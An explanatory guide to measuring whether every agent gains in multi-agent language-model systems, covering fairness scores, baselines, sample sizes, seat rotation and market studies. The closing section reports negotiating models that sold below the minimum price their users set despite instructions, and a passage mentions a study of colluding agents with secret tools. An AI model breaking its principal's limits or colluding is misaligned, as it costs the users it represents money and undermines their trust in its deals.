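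Benchmarks often measure only the total reward and how evenly it is shared. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) restates the five standard scores for GovSim, in which language-model agents harvest a shared resource month by month: how long the resource survives, the proportion of runs in which it survives to the end, the average gain per agent, equality (one minus the Gini coefficient), and the frequency of overuse. X and Y would get the same average gain (10) and the same equality score (0.689).

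### Scores that give weight to the worst-off

Nash welfare is the product of the agents' surpluses, which Nash's bargaining solution maximises. It accounts for the baseline and distinguishes X (10 × 6 × −1 = −60) from Y (12 × 2 × 1 = 24). If the agents can transfer points freely, the product is largest when they share the 15 points of surplus equally. The payoffs are then 11, 11 and 8, and the product is 125.

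The signs of the surpluses need checking before they are multiplied, because two negative surpluses give a positive product. Payoffs of 23, 5 and 2 leave B and C each one point below baseline, yet the product is 17 × −1 × −1 = 17, which is similar to Y's 24. The product is also zero whenever one agent only matches its baseline, however much the others gain.

The alpha-fair family lets the tester choose how much priority the worst-off agent gets. In the form given by *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020), the score is

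Σ *x*^(1−α) ÷ (1 − α), or Σ ln *x* when α = 1.

At α = 0 it is just the total. As α grows, the ranking comes to depend on the worst-off agent alone. In between, an extra point for one agent counts more than a point for a richer agent by the ratio of their payoffs raised to the power α. Under X, where A has 16 and C has 2, a point for C counts 8 times as much as a point for A at α = 1, and 64 times as much at α = 2. (Developers can also train agents on this score, as in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026).)

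Y beats X for every α above 0. A score that gives enough weight to the poorest agent can substitute for a baseline here only because the poorest agent is also the loser. Suppose instead that B could earn 10 alone and C only 1. The surpluses are then +10, +2 and +1 under X, and +12, −2 and +3 under Y. Now Y is the division with a loser, but it still has the higher alpha-fair scores because the payoffs haven't changed. It also has the higher ratio of lowest to highest payoff.

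Using surpluses instead of payoffs in the formula accounts for the baseline. At α = 1 this gives the logarithm of Nash welfare, but a negative surplus has no logarithm. At α = 2 a negative surplus produces a misleading score, which is worse than an error. C's surplus of −1 contributes −1/(−1) = +1, so X scores +0.73 and Y scores −1.58, and X ranks higher even though it leaves C below its baseline.

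### Where evenness scores mislead

An evenness score is perfect whenever payoffs are equal, even if everyone does badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Gini is 0 when both players cooperate and get 3 each, and when both defect and get 1 each. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found the same pattern in ten-round games between pairs of language models. Equality was high at mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and low at the joint payoffs in between, where one player exploited the other. A rise in equality may therefore mean that the exploiting player has started to cooperate or that the exploited player has started to defect.

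Evenness can also fall when everybody gains. If three agents go from 10 points each to 13, 12 and 11, the Gini rises from 0 to 0.037 and the Jain index drops from 1 to 0.995. *How to measure efficiency?* (2007) points out that the division with the highest Jain index may therefore leave room for everyone to gain.

The larger the group, the less one excluded agent raises the Gini. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) uses the Gini in a six-party negotiation where only five parties need to agree to a deal. If five parties gain 12 each and the sixth gains nothing, the Gini is 0.167, about half of what it is for X or Y. If one party in a hundred gained nothing and the rest gained equally, it would be 0.01.

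The largest possible Gini also depends on group size. *Headphones on the wire* (2017) derives a maximum of (*n* − 1)/*n* for *n* agents, which is 0.667 for three agents and 0.5 for two. Dividing by the maximum puts groups of different sizes on one scale, and X and Y then score 0.467. Published figures may or may not include this step. With two agents and no negative payoffs, one minus the ordinary Gini can't fall below 0.5, so the equality of 0.06 that Wei and colleagues measured between their two apple-pickers was presumably rescaled.

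#### Negative values and totals near zero

Computing the Gini on surpluses supplies the missing baseline, but X (+10, +6, −1) and Y (+12, +2, +1) still tie, at 0.489. With three agents, this Gini depends only on the total surplus and the gap between the highest and lowest, which are 15 and 11 in both cases.

More seriously, surpluses can be negative, and the Gini is not built for negative numbers. *Measuring inequality in society-oriented Lotka–Volterra-type kinetic equations* (2025) gives two conditions, that the mean must not be zero and that no value may be negative if the result is to stay between 0 and 1. Take X's surpluses and lower all three by the same amount, so that the gaps between agents never change:

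| Surpluses | Total | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| +10, +6, −1 | 15 | 0.489 |
| +5.5, +1.5, −5.5 | 1.5 | 4.89 |
| +5, +1, −6 | 0 | undefined |
| +4, 0, −7 | −3 | −2.44 |

Inoua (2021), in *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure*, repairs the formula by dividing by the mean of the absolute values. The score then stays well-behaved, but it falls to 0.431 for X and remains 0.489 for Y. X now looks more equal because C's loss adds to the denominator as if it were a gain. The Jain index makes the same mistake on surpluses, with 0.547 for X and 0.503 for Y, and its inventors warned that it requires non-negative values. (The new measure that Inoua proposes, variance divided by the mean of the squares, is exactly one minus the Jain index, so it can't separate X from Y either.)

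*Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) divides each state's reduction in infections or deaths by the number that actually occurred, then computes the Gini coefficient of these relative improvements. The division usefully removes the unit. But the score covers only improvements of zero or more, so it is undefined for a policy that makes any state worse off. It suits a second step, after the tester has established that no state is worse off.

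#### Episodes in which nobody gets anything

The Gini coefficient is undefined when every payoff is zero, because it becomes zero divided by zero. This happens in Wyse and colleagues' board game whenever neither player reaches its goal. The tester can count such an episode as perfectly equal or leave it out, but either choice hides the players' failure. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) bases its main result on cumulative scores. As a check, it also averages the Gini game by game, leaving out a small number of games with totals near zero.

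Leaving out failed episodes does little harm when they are rare, but they can be common. Suppose the three agents reach division Y in 4 episodes out of 10 and get nothing in the other 6. The average Gini is 0.311, but it covers only the four episodes in which every agent gained. Over all ten, the agents average 7.2, 3.2 and 1.6 points, which leaves B 2.8 points and C 1.4 points below their baselines. Computing the Gini from cumulative payoffs avoids the division by zero and includes the failures. It also treats agents that take turns winning as equal, which is appropriate for questions about lasting loss but not about single episodes.

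#### Small counts

When agents complete only a few tasks, some will complete more than others by chance, so the Gini coefficient will be high even if the system favours nobody. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (*More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, 2026) ran groups of ten identical agents for 20 rounds on tasks that required information held by other agents. Agents lost nothing by sharing it. The ten copies of GPT-4.1-mini had by far the highest Gini of the eight models tested, 0.443, but they completed an average of only 11.8 tasks between them. Assigning 12 tasks to ten agents at random gives almost the same expected Gini, 0.44.

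The chance level falls as the counts rise, so similar Ginis can mean different things:

| Model | Tasks completed by the group | Measured Gini | Gini expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 0.443 | 0.44 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 0.206 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 0.217 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 0.035 | 0.13 |

The groups running o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash look equally uneven, but o3's tasks were spread more evenly than random assignment would spread them. Random assignment is only a rough comparison, since every agent always had two open tasks and could not collect an unlimited number. The comparison still shows that GPT-4.1-mini's high Gini coefficient is not evidence of favouritism.

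### Equality and proportionality

Some unequal divisions are fair because the agents did unequal amounts of work. Jain and colleagues account for unequal entitlements by dividing each customer's allocation by what that customer is entitled to, then computing their index on the results. If one of two customers pays twice as much as the other, the index is 1 when that customer gets two thirds of the total.

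Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks*, do the same for a network whose agents contribute data and receive a quota of AI use in return. They divide each agent's quota by the value of its data to get a reward rate, then compute the Jain index and the Gini of these rates. In the running example, this reverses the usual judgement of X. Suppose that A, B and C completed 8, 6 and 1 parts of the joint job. Under X each agent gets exactly 2 points per part, so the Jain index of the rates is 1. Under Y the rates are 2.25, 1.33 and 4, and the index is 0.839. But C gets only 2 points under X when it could have earned 3 elsewhere, and dividing the points by contribution doesn't take that loss into account.

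The reward rate can also mislead. Du and colleagues set it to 0 for an agent that contributes nothing, which is harmless in their system because such an agent also receives nothing. If agents can take without contributing, however, a free rider with 10 points would have a rate of 0 and would look like the worst-treated member of the group.

Contribution is also harder to measure than payoff. Wei and colleagues record how much labour each agent puts into the public good, and score its evenness with the same formula they use for rewards. But these two scores don't show whether the agents who did the work got the rewards. If one agent does all the cleaning and one agent gets all the apples, both scores are 0, whether or not it is the same agent. The Shapley value measures contribution more thoroughly, but it requires the earnings of every possible subgroup, which means 7 groups for three agents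 and 1,023 for ten.

The choice between equal and proportional rewards depends partly on how each affects later behaviour. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulated simple agents (not language models) that contribute to shared pools with their neighbours and tend to copy strategies that earn high rewards. When the pools divided rewards equally, cooperation fell to nearly zero because agents who contributed nothing received the same share. When rewards were proportional to contributions, about half the agents cooperated, but the Gini coefficient was around 0.65. Agents whose resources fell below a minimum could no longer contribute, so under the proportional rule they received nothing.

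Different fairness scores can rank the same proposals differently. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had pairs of language-model agents negotiate over scarce hospital resources for eight patients, and scored the proposals by how much of each patient's need they met. One agent in each pair was given the principles of an ethical theory. With care ethics, that agent's final proposals were the most even, with a Gini of 0.131, and met 70.3% of the worst-off patient's needs on average. With prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the disadvantaged, they were less even, with a Gini of 0.227, but met 74.3% of those needs. A tester who computes several fairness scores can therefore influence the verdict by reporting the most favorable one, so it is better to choose the score in advance.

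### Comparing classes of agents

The scores so far treat agents as individuals. A tester may instead want to know whether a whole class does worse, such as the agents that run on a cheaper model. La Malfa and colleagues adapt three definitions from research on bias in machine learning:

- *Demographic parity* means equal expected rewards for agents that differ only in a protected attribute.
- *Conditional statistical parity* requires this only among agents that share some legitimate factor, for instance cars in the same speed range.
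- *Counterfactual fairness* holds when an agent's expected reward would stay the same if its protected attribute were different.

One measure of demographic parity violation takes each matched pair, subtracts the reward of the agent without the attribute from that of the agent with it, and adds up the differences. The sum is 0 if parity holds, but it can also be 0 if parity fails, because positive and negative differences cancel. Suppose the attribute is use of the small model and agents are matched by role. If planners get 12 points on the large model and 9 on the small one, while coders get 7 on the large model and 10 on the small one, the differences are −3 and +3, which sum to 0. Reporting each difference, or the average absolute difference (here 3), avoids this problem.

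Taken literally, their formula for counterfactual fairness is always satisfied. It flips the attribute but keeps every agent's behaviour, the rewards and the rules of the environment fixed. None of these takes the attribute as an input, so the expected rewards can't change. A useful test has to let the change affect how the other agents behave. For example, the tester could tell A and B that C runs on a smaller model when it doesn't, rerun the episodes and compare C's payoffs.

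Like the Gini, parity leaves out the baseline. If an agent on the small model gets 9 points and its counterpart gets 12, the small-model agent is behind. But if the two would have earned 5 and 10 alone, it has gained 4 points from cooperating and its counterpart only 2. Computing the same differences on surpluses shows which class gains less from cooperating, and that class's average surplus shows whether it does worse than it would alone.

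### A minimal report

Four items are enough for a reader to check a claim of mutual benefit: every agent's payoff next to its baseline, the smallest surplus with its uncertainty, one fairness score, and the total. Suppose that the three agents play 50 episodes, of which 30 end in division X and 20 in division Y. The report would be:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 16.8 | 10.4 | 2.8 | 30 |
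| Baseline | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| Average surplus | +10.8 | +4.4 | −0.2 | +15 |

Smallest surplus: −0.2, for agent C (95% interval −0.48 to +0.08). Gini of the average payoffs: 0.311.

The full list of payoffs matters most, because a reader who prefers another score or baseline can recompute everything from it. The items should be reported separately, because a weighted average would let a high total offset an agent's loss, and the report is supposed to reveal such losses.

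The fairness score also needs an interval and a statement of what it counts. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) reports both for a working economy with 22 seats. The Gini is 0.582 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.72) when the payoff includes taxes and refunds, and 0.745 (0.57 to 0.84) when the payoff is the raw number of items each agent has created. The first figure is below the study's reference level of 0.7 and the second is above it, but both intervals include 0.7, so the Gini could be on either side of that level under either definition.

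The interval for C in the example treats the baseline of 3 as exact. If the tester measured the baseline in solo runs, the interval also has to include the uncertainty of those runs. When several agents have similar averages, the smallest surplus also tends to be too low, because the minimum comes from whichever of them had the worst luck. Even without these complications, the interval includes zero, so the 50 episodes are compatible with a small average loss for C and with no loss.

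## Telling a chronic loser from an unlucky one

One episode isn't enough to identify a chronic loser, because some agent always comes last unless there is a tie. Suppose four identical agents cooperate, and each agent's surplus from cooperating is independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 3 points across episodes. The lowest of the four surpluses averages about −2.1 points, or 1.03 standard deviations below the mean. At least one agent has a negative surplus in 84% of episodes, although all four benefit from cooperation on average.

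Repetition shrinks this effect. Over 56 episodes, the lowest of the four averages is only about 0.4 points below the mean, at +0.6. An agent is a chronic loser in practice if its average surplus is below zero by more than chance would explain, over a number of episodes that the tester chose beforehand. The check has four steps:

1. Decide what "the same agent" means.
2. Rotate the models through the seats.
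3. Repeat the task for the planned number of episodes.
4. Estimate each agent's mean surplus, with an interval.

### What counts as the same agent

"Agent C" can mean a model, a seat, a user or just a name in the prompt, and a pattern of losses tied to one of these may not appear for the others. The tester has to choose which one to track before seeing the results. If the tester tries several groupings of the same episodes afterward, one of them will probably show a chronic loser by chance.

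A model's name may not define an agent precisely enough, because fine-tuning can change how much the agent gives away. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) gave one agent $100 and told it to keep as much as possible while another agent asked for money. Qwen3-8B gave away 12% of its money on average, while a version the researchers had fine-tuned on persuasive dialogues gave away 84%.

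An agent's results also depend on the software around its model. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a model and its harness (the program that supplies its tools and manages its context) as one agent. In three-player board games, GPT-5.6-Sol outranked about 75% of its opponents with either of two harnesses. But in the game Brass: Birmingham, it outranked 96% with one and 67% with the other. Each of those two figures comes from only 12 matches.

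Users are harder to rotate because they bring their own goals and valuations. The tester can instead assign models to users at random, as Anthropic did in Project Deal.

### How many episodes it takes

Suppose agent C's surplus averages −1 over 20 episodes, with a standard deviation of 3. The standard error is 3 ÷ √20 = 0.67, and the 95% interval runs from −2.4 to +0.4. Even in a one-sided test for a loss, an agent with no true loss would do at least this badly about 8% of the time. These 20 episodes therefore aren't enough to establish that C loses on average.

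The number of episodes needed is approximately

*n* = ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) × standard deviation ÷ average loss)²,

where *z*₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test and *z*₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size. For a loss of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, this gives 56 episodes. If the tester checks all three agents and would report any loser, each test should use a third of the 5%. That raises *z*₁ to 2.13 and the number of episodes to 80.

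Halving the loss quadruples the number of episodes needed to detect it. In the 50-episode report above, C's average surplus was −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.98. Detecting a true loss of that size would take about 150 episodes for C alone. If the baseline comes from separate solo runs that vary as much as the joint ones, the first example needs 112 solo and 112 joint episodes instead of 56.

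Tests on real agents can need large samples too. Zhang and colleagues' two GPT-5.6-Sol agents played 120 matches each, and the 95% interval for the difference between their overall scores still ran from −8.6 to +9.3 percentage points.

Counting last places is a quicker check. If three equal agents play 20 episodes, a particular one has a 1.3% chance of coming last 12 or more times. That figure applies only if the tester suspected that agent beforehand. Otherwise, the relevant figure is the chance that any of the three does so, which is three times as high, about 4%, because two agents can't both come last 12 times in 20 episodes. Coming last this often doesn't show that an agent loses by cooperating, since C gains in division Y despite coming last.

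A tester who doesn't suspect a particular agent in advance can use one batch of episodes to find the agent with the lowest average, then test that agent on a fresh batch. The test needs no correction for comparing three agents, and any bad luck that put the agent last in the first batch doesn't affect the second.

A tester can claim that everyone gains only if the interval for each agent's gain lies entirely above zero. Finding no loser isn't enough, because a small test will miss most losses.

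#### Removing luck from the scores

Testers can also make the results less noisy, so that they need fewer episodes. *Text Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tested each mahjong-playing agent on 25 random seeds, which fix the chance events in a game. It ran each seed four times with the agent in a different seat each time, so a lucky deal for one seat can't favour one agent over another. The four games on a seed are related, so the paper calculates standard errors by seed instead of by game for its longer runs.

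This design also allows a check of the test software. Four copies of a program that always makes the same choice in the same position must get equal results after a full rotation. In the paper's 32-game check, the results were equal, at 8 each.

When the rules include a lottery, the tester can score players on its expected result. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six players contribute to a shared pool. If the pool missed its target, a catastrophe could wipe out everyone's savings. The researchers scored each player by its average earnings if the lottery were run many times on the same contributions. If the pool misses its target and the risk is 50%, a player with 20 units left always scores 10, instead of 0 or 20.

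### Rotating models through seats

Suppose model R always has the reviewer's seat in a team of three and averages a surplus of −2. Either the model or the seat could be responsible. Rotating models P, Q and R through all three seats might give these average surpluses:

| | Planner | Coder | Reviewer | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | +7 | +5 | 0 | +4 |
| Model Q | +6 | +4 | −1 | +3 |
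| Model R | +5 | +3 | −2 | +2 |
| Seat's average | +6 | +4 | −1 | +3 |

R is the weakest model, but it gains 2 points on average. The reviewer's seat loses 1 point on average, so if each user always keeps the same seat, we should worry about the reviewer's user.

In this table each cell equals the model's average plus the seat's average minus the overall average. For R as reviewer, that is 2 − 1 − 3 = −2. A cell far from this sum would suggest an effect specific to that pairing of model and seat, such as a model that does badly only as reviewer.

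With 84 episodes, every seat and every model has 84 results, but each combination of seat and model has only 28. Detecting a losing seat or model therefore takes far fewer episodes than detecting a losing combination. The three results from one episode depend on each other, so intervals should come from resampling whole episodes, as Zhang and colleagues do with matches.

Three arrangements (PQR, QRP and RPQ) are enough to put each model in each seat once. But Q speaks immediately after P in two of them, and P never speaks immediately after Q. Using all six orders removes this imbalance.

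#### Seat effects in negotiations

An agent's role and speaking order can matter about as much as which model it is. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had 13 language models negotiate, pairing every model with every other in both roles and balancing the speaking order. They measured each side's share of the joint surplus, with no deal as the baseline. They modeled the log-odds of that share as the sum of the difference in the two models' skill, an effect of the role and an effect of speaking first.

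In the price-bargaining scenario, two equally skilled off-the-shelf models would split the surplus about 62 to 38 because of their roles alone, though the side with 38% still gains by making a deal. Moving a model from the worse role to the better one raises the log-odds of its share by 0.95, almost as much as the 1.01 from replacing the weakest of the 13 models with the strongest. Speaking first was a smaller disadvantage, equivalent to a split of about 46 to 54.

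*TERMS-Bench* (2026) also splits each model's results by role, and nearly every model captured more of the surplus as seller than as buyer.

In Sadab and colleagues' game, the holder starts with $100 and can only keep it or give it away. Compared with refusing every request, giving can't leave the holder better off or the asker worse off. The size of the holder's loss depends more on which agent is the holder than on which is the asker. Fifteen agents played one another in both roles over 1,049 games. The holder's identity accounted for 47% of the variation in the amount given, the asker's for 2%, and the particular pairing for 3%. Without the five most extreme agents, the holder's share was 22% and the asker's was 4%.

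An agent's results in one role may be a poor guide to its results in the other. Across the fifteen agents, success as holder was nearly uncorrelated with success as asker (0.14). Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was one of the better askers but gave away 30% of its money as holder.

Whether a seat is worse can also depend on which payoff is measured. *CalBench* (2026), in which agents schedule meetings by exchanging messages, found that first speakers gave away more private information than later speakers (4.71 against 3.78 on its privacy-loss score), but the two groups' scheduling costs were practically the same (1.84 and 1.86).

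### Losses against one partner

Rotating the same three models through the seats can't isolate the effect of partners, because P always plays with Q and R. The tester also has to change who is in the group, for instance by adding a fourth model or running P with two copies of Q.

An agent's average surplus can hide a loss with a particular partner. An agent with surpluses of +4, +4 and −5 against three partners averages +1, but a user whose agent always meets the third partner loses 5 points each time. In Huynh and colleagues' game, if one partner stopped contributing in the last round and the others contributed exactly their fair share, the whole group often missed its target. Groups that had contributed more than necessary could still reach the target.

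Which agent comes last can also depend on how the tester assigns partners. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares five models over 100 rounds. With fixed partners, Phi came last with 177 points, and Llama was next lowest with 240. With shuffled partners, Llama came last with 233 points and Phi earned 248, although a gap that small could be chance.

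Testing each partner separately requires many more episodes. With ten partners, a loss of 1 point and a standard deviation of 3, correcting for ten tests raises the requirement to 106 episodes per partner. A tester who can't run that many should concentrate on the partners the agent will meet.

### Agents that take turns

When agents take turns receiving the larger rewards, their rewards are unequal in each episode but even out over time. Suppose the three agents in the running example always end up with 16, 12 and 2 points, as in division X, but which agent gets which amount can change from one episode to the next. The table compares the Gini coefficient within each episode with the Gini coefficient of the running totals.

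| Who gets 16, 12 and 2 | Gini within each episode | Gini of totals after 30 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| The same agents every time | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| A random order every time | 0.311 | about 0.05 |
| Each agent in turn | 0.311 | 0 |

When the agents take turns, each averages 10 points, so A and B gain 4 over working alone and C gains 7. Each still has a negative surplus in every third episode. When the order is random, the Gini coefficient of their total points keeps falling as episodes accumulate. If it instead levels off well above zero, some agents are persistently getting less than others, and their surpluses show whether they are also doing worse than they would alone.

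Equal totals don't guarantee regular turns. An agent that waits a long time for its share may miss deadlines, even if it catches up later. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, propose a family of turn-taking scores for contests over a prize that only one agent can win outright. For *n* agents, the scores look at every run of *n* consecutive episodes. When there are no ties, one of them, EALT, is the fraction of the agents that win within such a run, averaged over all the runs. Here it is for three agents:

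| Winners of nine episodes | Wins for A, B and C | EALT |
|---|---|---|
| A B C A B C A B C | 3, 3, 3 | 1 |
| A A A B B B C C C | 3, 3, 3 | 0.52 |
| A every time | 9, 0, 0 | 0.33 |
| A random agent every time | 3, 3, 3 on average | 0.70 on average |

A score of 0.70 is therefore no evidence of turn-taking among three agents, and the chance level has to accompany the score.

The researchers tested simple learning programs, not language models. With five programs, the reward fairness score was 0.96 out of 1, but EALT was 0.10, compared with 0.41 for agents that moved at random. EALT also falls when agents collide and nobody wins outright, so a low EALT doesn't identify a loser. The reward fairness score is worse for this purpose because it leaves out any agent that received nothing.

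*Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster score that combines each agent's number of wins with its average wait between them. The published formula is a poor test of regularity because an agent's waits always add up to the number of episodes it didn't win, so the average wait depends only on how often it won and whether it won the first or last episode. The first two rows of the table both score 0.96. The longest wait is a simpler measure that distinguishes them, since it is 2 episodes in the first row and 6 in the second.

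Agents can change their actions often without taking turns. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran pairs of small language models through ten-round games, including Snowdrift. In that game, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. Without messages, both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B changed their action after every round in 583 of 600 pairs. In 88% of those pairs, they moved together between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, averaging 1.5 points each per round. Taking turns to defect would have averaged 3. Both patterns give the two players equal totals, so only the sequence of actions, or a comparison with the best available score, shows the difference.

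### When episodes depend on one another

The sample-size formula assumes independent episodes. Agents that remember earlier episodes violate this assumption, since one bad deal can affect the next ten.

If neighbouring episodes are correlated at *r* and the correlation fades steadily with distance, *n* episodes carry about as much information as *n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*) independent ones. With *r* = 0.5, 56 episodes count as about 19, and the tester needs 168 to get the planned power. Turn-taking makes the correlation negative, because a good episode tends to follow a bad one. The ordinary interval is then too wide, and the tester may miss a real loss.

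A safer method is to run many separate series, clear the agents' memory between them, and treat each series average as one result. Twelve series of ten episodes then count as 12 results, not 120. Lorè and colleagues apply the same principle by resampling whole pairs of agents instead of single rounds.

Separate series also reveal losses that last but start by accident. Suppose the agents make a habit of the first division they happen to agree on. C may then lose in every episode of one series and B in every episode of the next, so neither is a chronic loser across series. But if the real system never clears its memory, whichever agent loses at the start by chance keeps losing, and so does its user. The tester should therefore report how often a series produces a persistent loser, as well as each agent's average across series.

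### Language, units and labels

Prompt details can change the measured surplus even when the task stays the same. In a buying and selling game, *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) found that GPT-3.5's advantage as seller was between 0.2 and 0.9 in English and between −2.0 and −0.4 in Gujarati. Its advantage as buyer fell from about 27 to about 21. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the result shows that changing the language can change the sign of a small effect.

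The payoff unit should also stay fixed. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves each agent's best choice unchanged, but it may change what a language model does. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tests this in English and Vietnamese.

Labels and the order of options can create what looks like a seat effect. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) had language models play a game in which two players want to choose the same event but prefer different ones. Eleven of the twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on the event preferred by the player in the first seat, whichever model sat there. That event was also listed first, so the models may have favoured either the seat or the first option. Swapping the order of the options in half the episodes would separate the two explanations.

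*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) takes similar precautions in its negotiation tests. It runs each configuration twice, swapping which agent speaks first, and varies the names of the resources so that the result doesn't depend on any one name.

If the real system will use one language, one unit and one set of labels, the tester should keep those throughout. If it will use several, the tester should rotate them along with the seats.

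## When the losing agent runs on a weaker model

An agent may lose regularly because its model is weaker than the other agents' models. Researchers have studied this mostly in markets, where each agent bargains for a different person and a worse price costs that person money.

### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a week-long market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each person for a few minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The company turned each person's answers into instructions for their agent and gave it $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

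Four copies of the market ran in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants learned of the difference only at the end. They exchanged the real goods according to the results of one of the all-Opus markets, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

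This design allows comparison of the same person, or the same item, under both models. The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The intervals are approximate and were calculated from the published estimates and p-values.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deals closed per person | +2.07 | +0.8 to +3.3 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | −0.2 to +13.5 |
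| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

The price effects are large for a market with a median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The difference in the number of deals is also large, given that the average person made 5.4 purchases and sales combined in the real market.

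In another published comparison, Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers an average of $24.18 and Opus buyers $18.63. The $5.55 difference overstates how much Haiku buyers overpaid, because the two averages cover different items. The estimate for the same item is $2.45. Anthropic acknowledges that even this could be too high, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

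### Worse than other users, or worse than not trading

Haiku users did worse than Opus users. To know whether Haiku users lost by taking part, we need to compare their results with simply keeping their money and belongings.

Suppose a seller would accept $8 for an item that Opus sells for $12. If Haiku gets $2.68 less, the item sells for $9.32 and the seller's surplus falls from $4 to $1.32, which is still better than no sale. If the seller's minimum were $10, selling at $9.32 would mean a loss of 68 cents. A missed deal has a surplus of zero, so when Haiku closes two fewer deals, its users miss out on gains but are no worse off than if they hadn't traded.

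The interviews recorded sellers' minimum prices, so a tester could run this check on the actual sales. The published results compare the two models instead. Haiku users did worse than users of the other model, but mutual benefit may still have held in all four markets.

Even the relative loss from worse prices wouldn't show up in the total payoff, because a price only moves money between buyer and seller. The $2.68 that a Haiku seller misses stays with the buyer. Only the missing deals reduce the total.

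A user can also lose with the stronger model. One participant found at the exchange that his agent, which ran on Opus, had bought the same snowboard he already owned. The price may have been reasonable, but a second one was probably worth less to him than he paid.

### Deals below the user's limit

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) compared results directly with the no-deal baseline in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. In their simulations, each buyer has a maximum price and each seller a minimum price, and neither knows the other's. If they agree, the buyer's surplus is its maximum minus the price, and the seller's is the price minus its minimum. If they don't, both get zero.

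Five models played both buyer and seller against one another and against copies of themselves, for 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 product listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The seller posted an opening price, and the two sides had up to ten rounds to agree. In 400 listings, some price would benefit both sides. In the other 200, the buyer's maximum was below the seller's minimum, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off and the right result was no deal. The prompts told the agents never to go past their limits.

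| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Sold below its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 1.9% |

The first two columns cover deals that benefited both sides. The last covers the 200 listings where no such deal existed.

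Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest buyer. It gave up about 67% of its remaining surplus in each round, compared with 47% for o3, and it settled or walked away soonest. Despite these larger concessions, it reached agreement least often of the five, in 86% of the negotiations where a good deal existed, compared with 98% for o3. If we count failed negotiations as zero, Flash obtained 21% of the available surplus as buyer and o3 obtained 46%. Flash's disadvantage was greatest on cheap items, where the range of acceptable prices tends to be narrow. It kept 17% of the surplus when its maximum price was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest.

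All of these shares are above zero, so a person who sends Flash to buy something does better than with no deal, though worse than an o3 user. In the 400 listings with a good deal available, every model broke its own limit less than 1% of the time.

Real losses occurred mainly among sellers in the other 200 listings, usually when o3 was the buyer. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own minimum in 23 of 200 negotiations (11.5%). Its average over all five buyers is 2.3%, exactly a fifth of that, so it never made such a sale to the other four. The same is true of Flash, which sold below its minimum in 9.5% of negotiations with o3 and 1.9% on average. Averaging over buyers therefore suggests a low rate of loss in general, although all of these two models' losses came from sales to o3.

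Whether GPT-4.1's user loses money on average depends on the mix of negotiations. If the agent met only o3 buyers who could not afford its minimum, its average surplus would almost certainly be negative, because it would sometimes sell below that minimum and nearly all its other negotiations would end at zero. With the mix in the simulations, the average is probably positive, because sellers facing o3 kept at least 38% of the surplus on average when a good deal existed, whichever model they ran on. That isn't certain, since the rates measure only how often a seller broke its limit, not how much money it lost. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may keep to their limits better.

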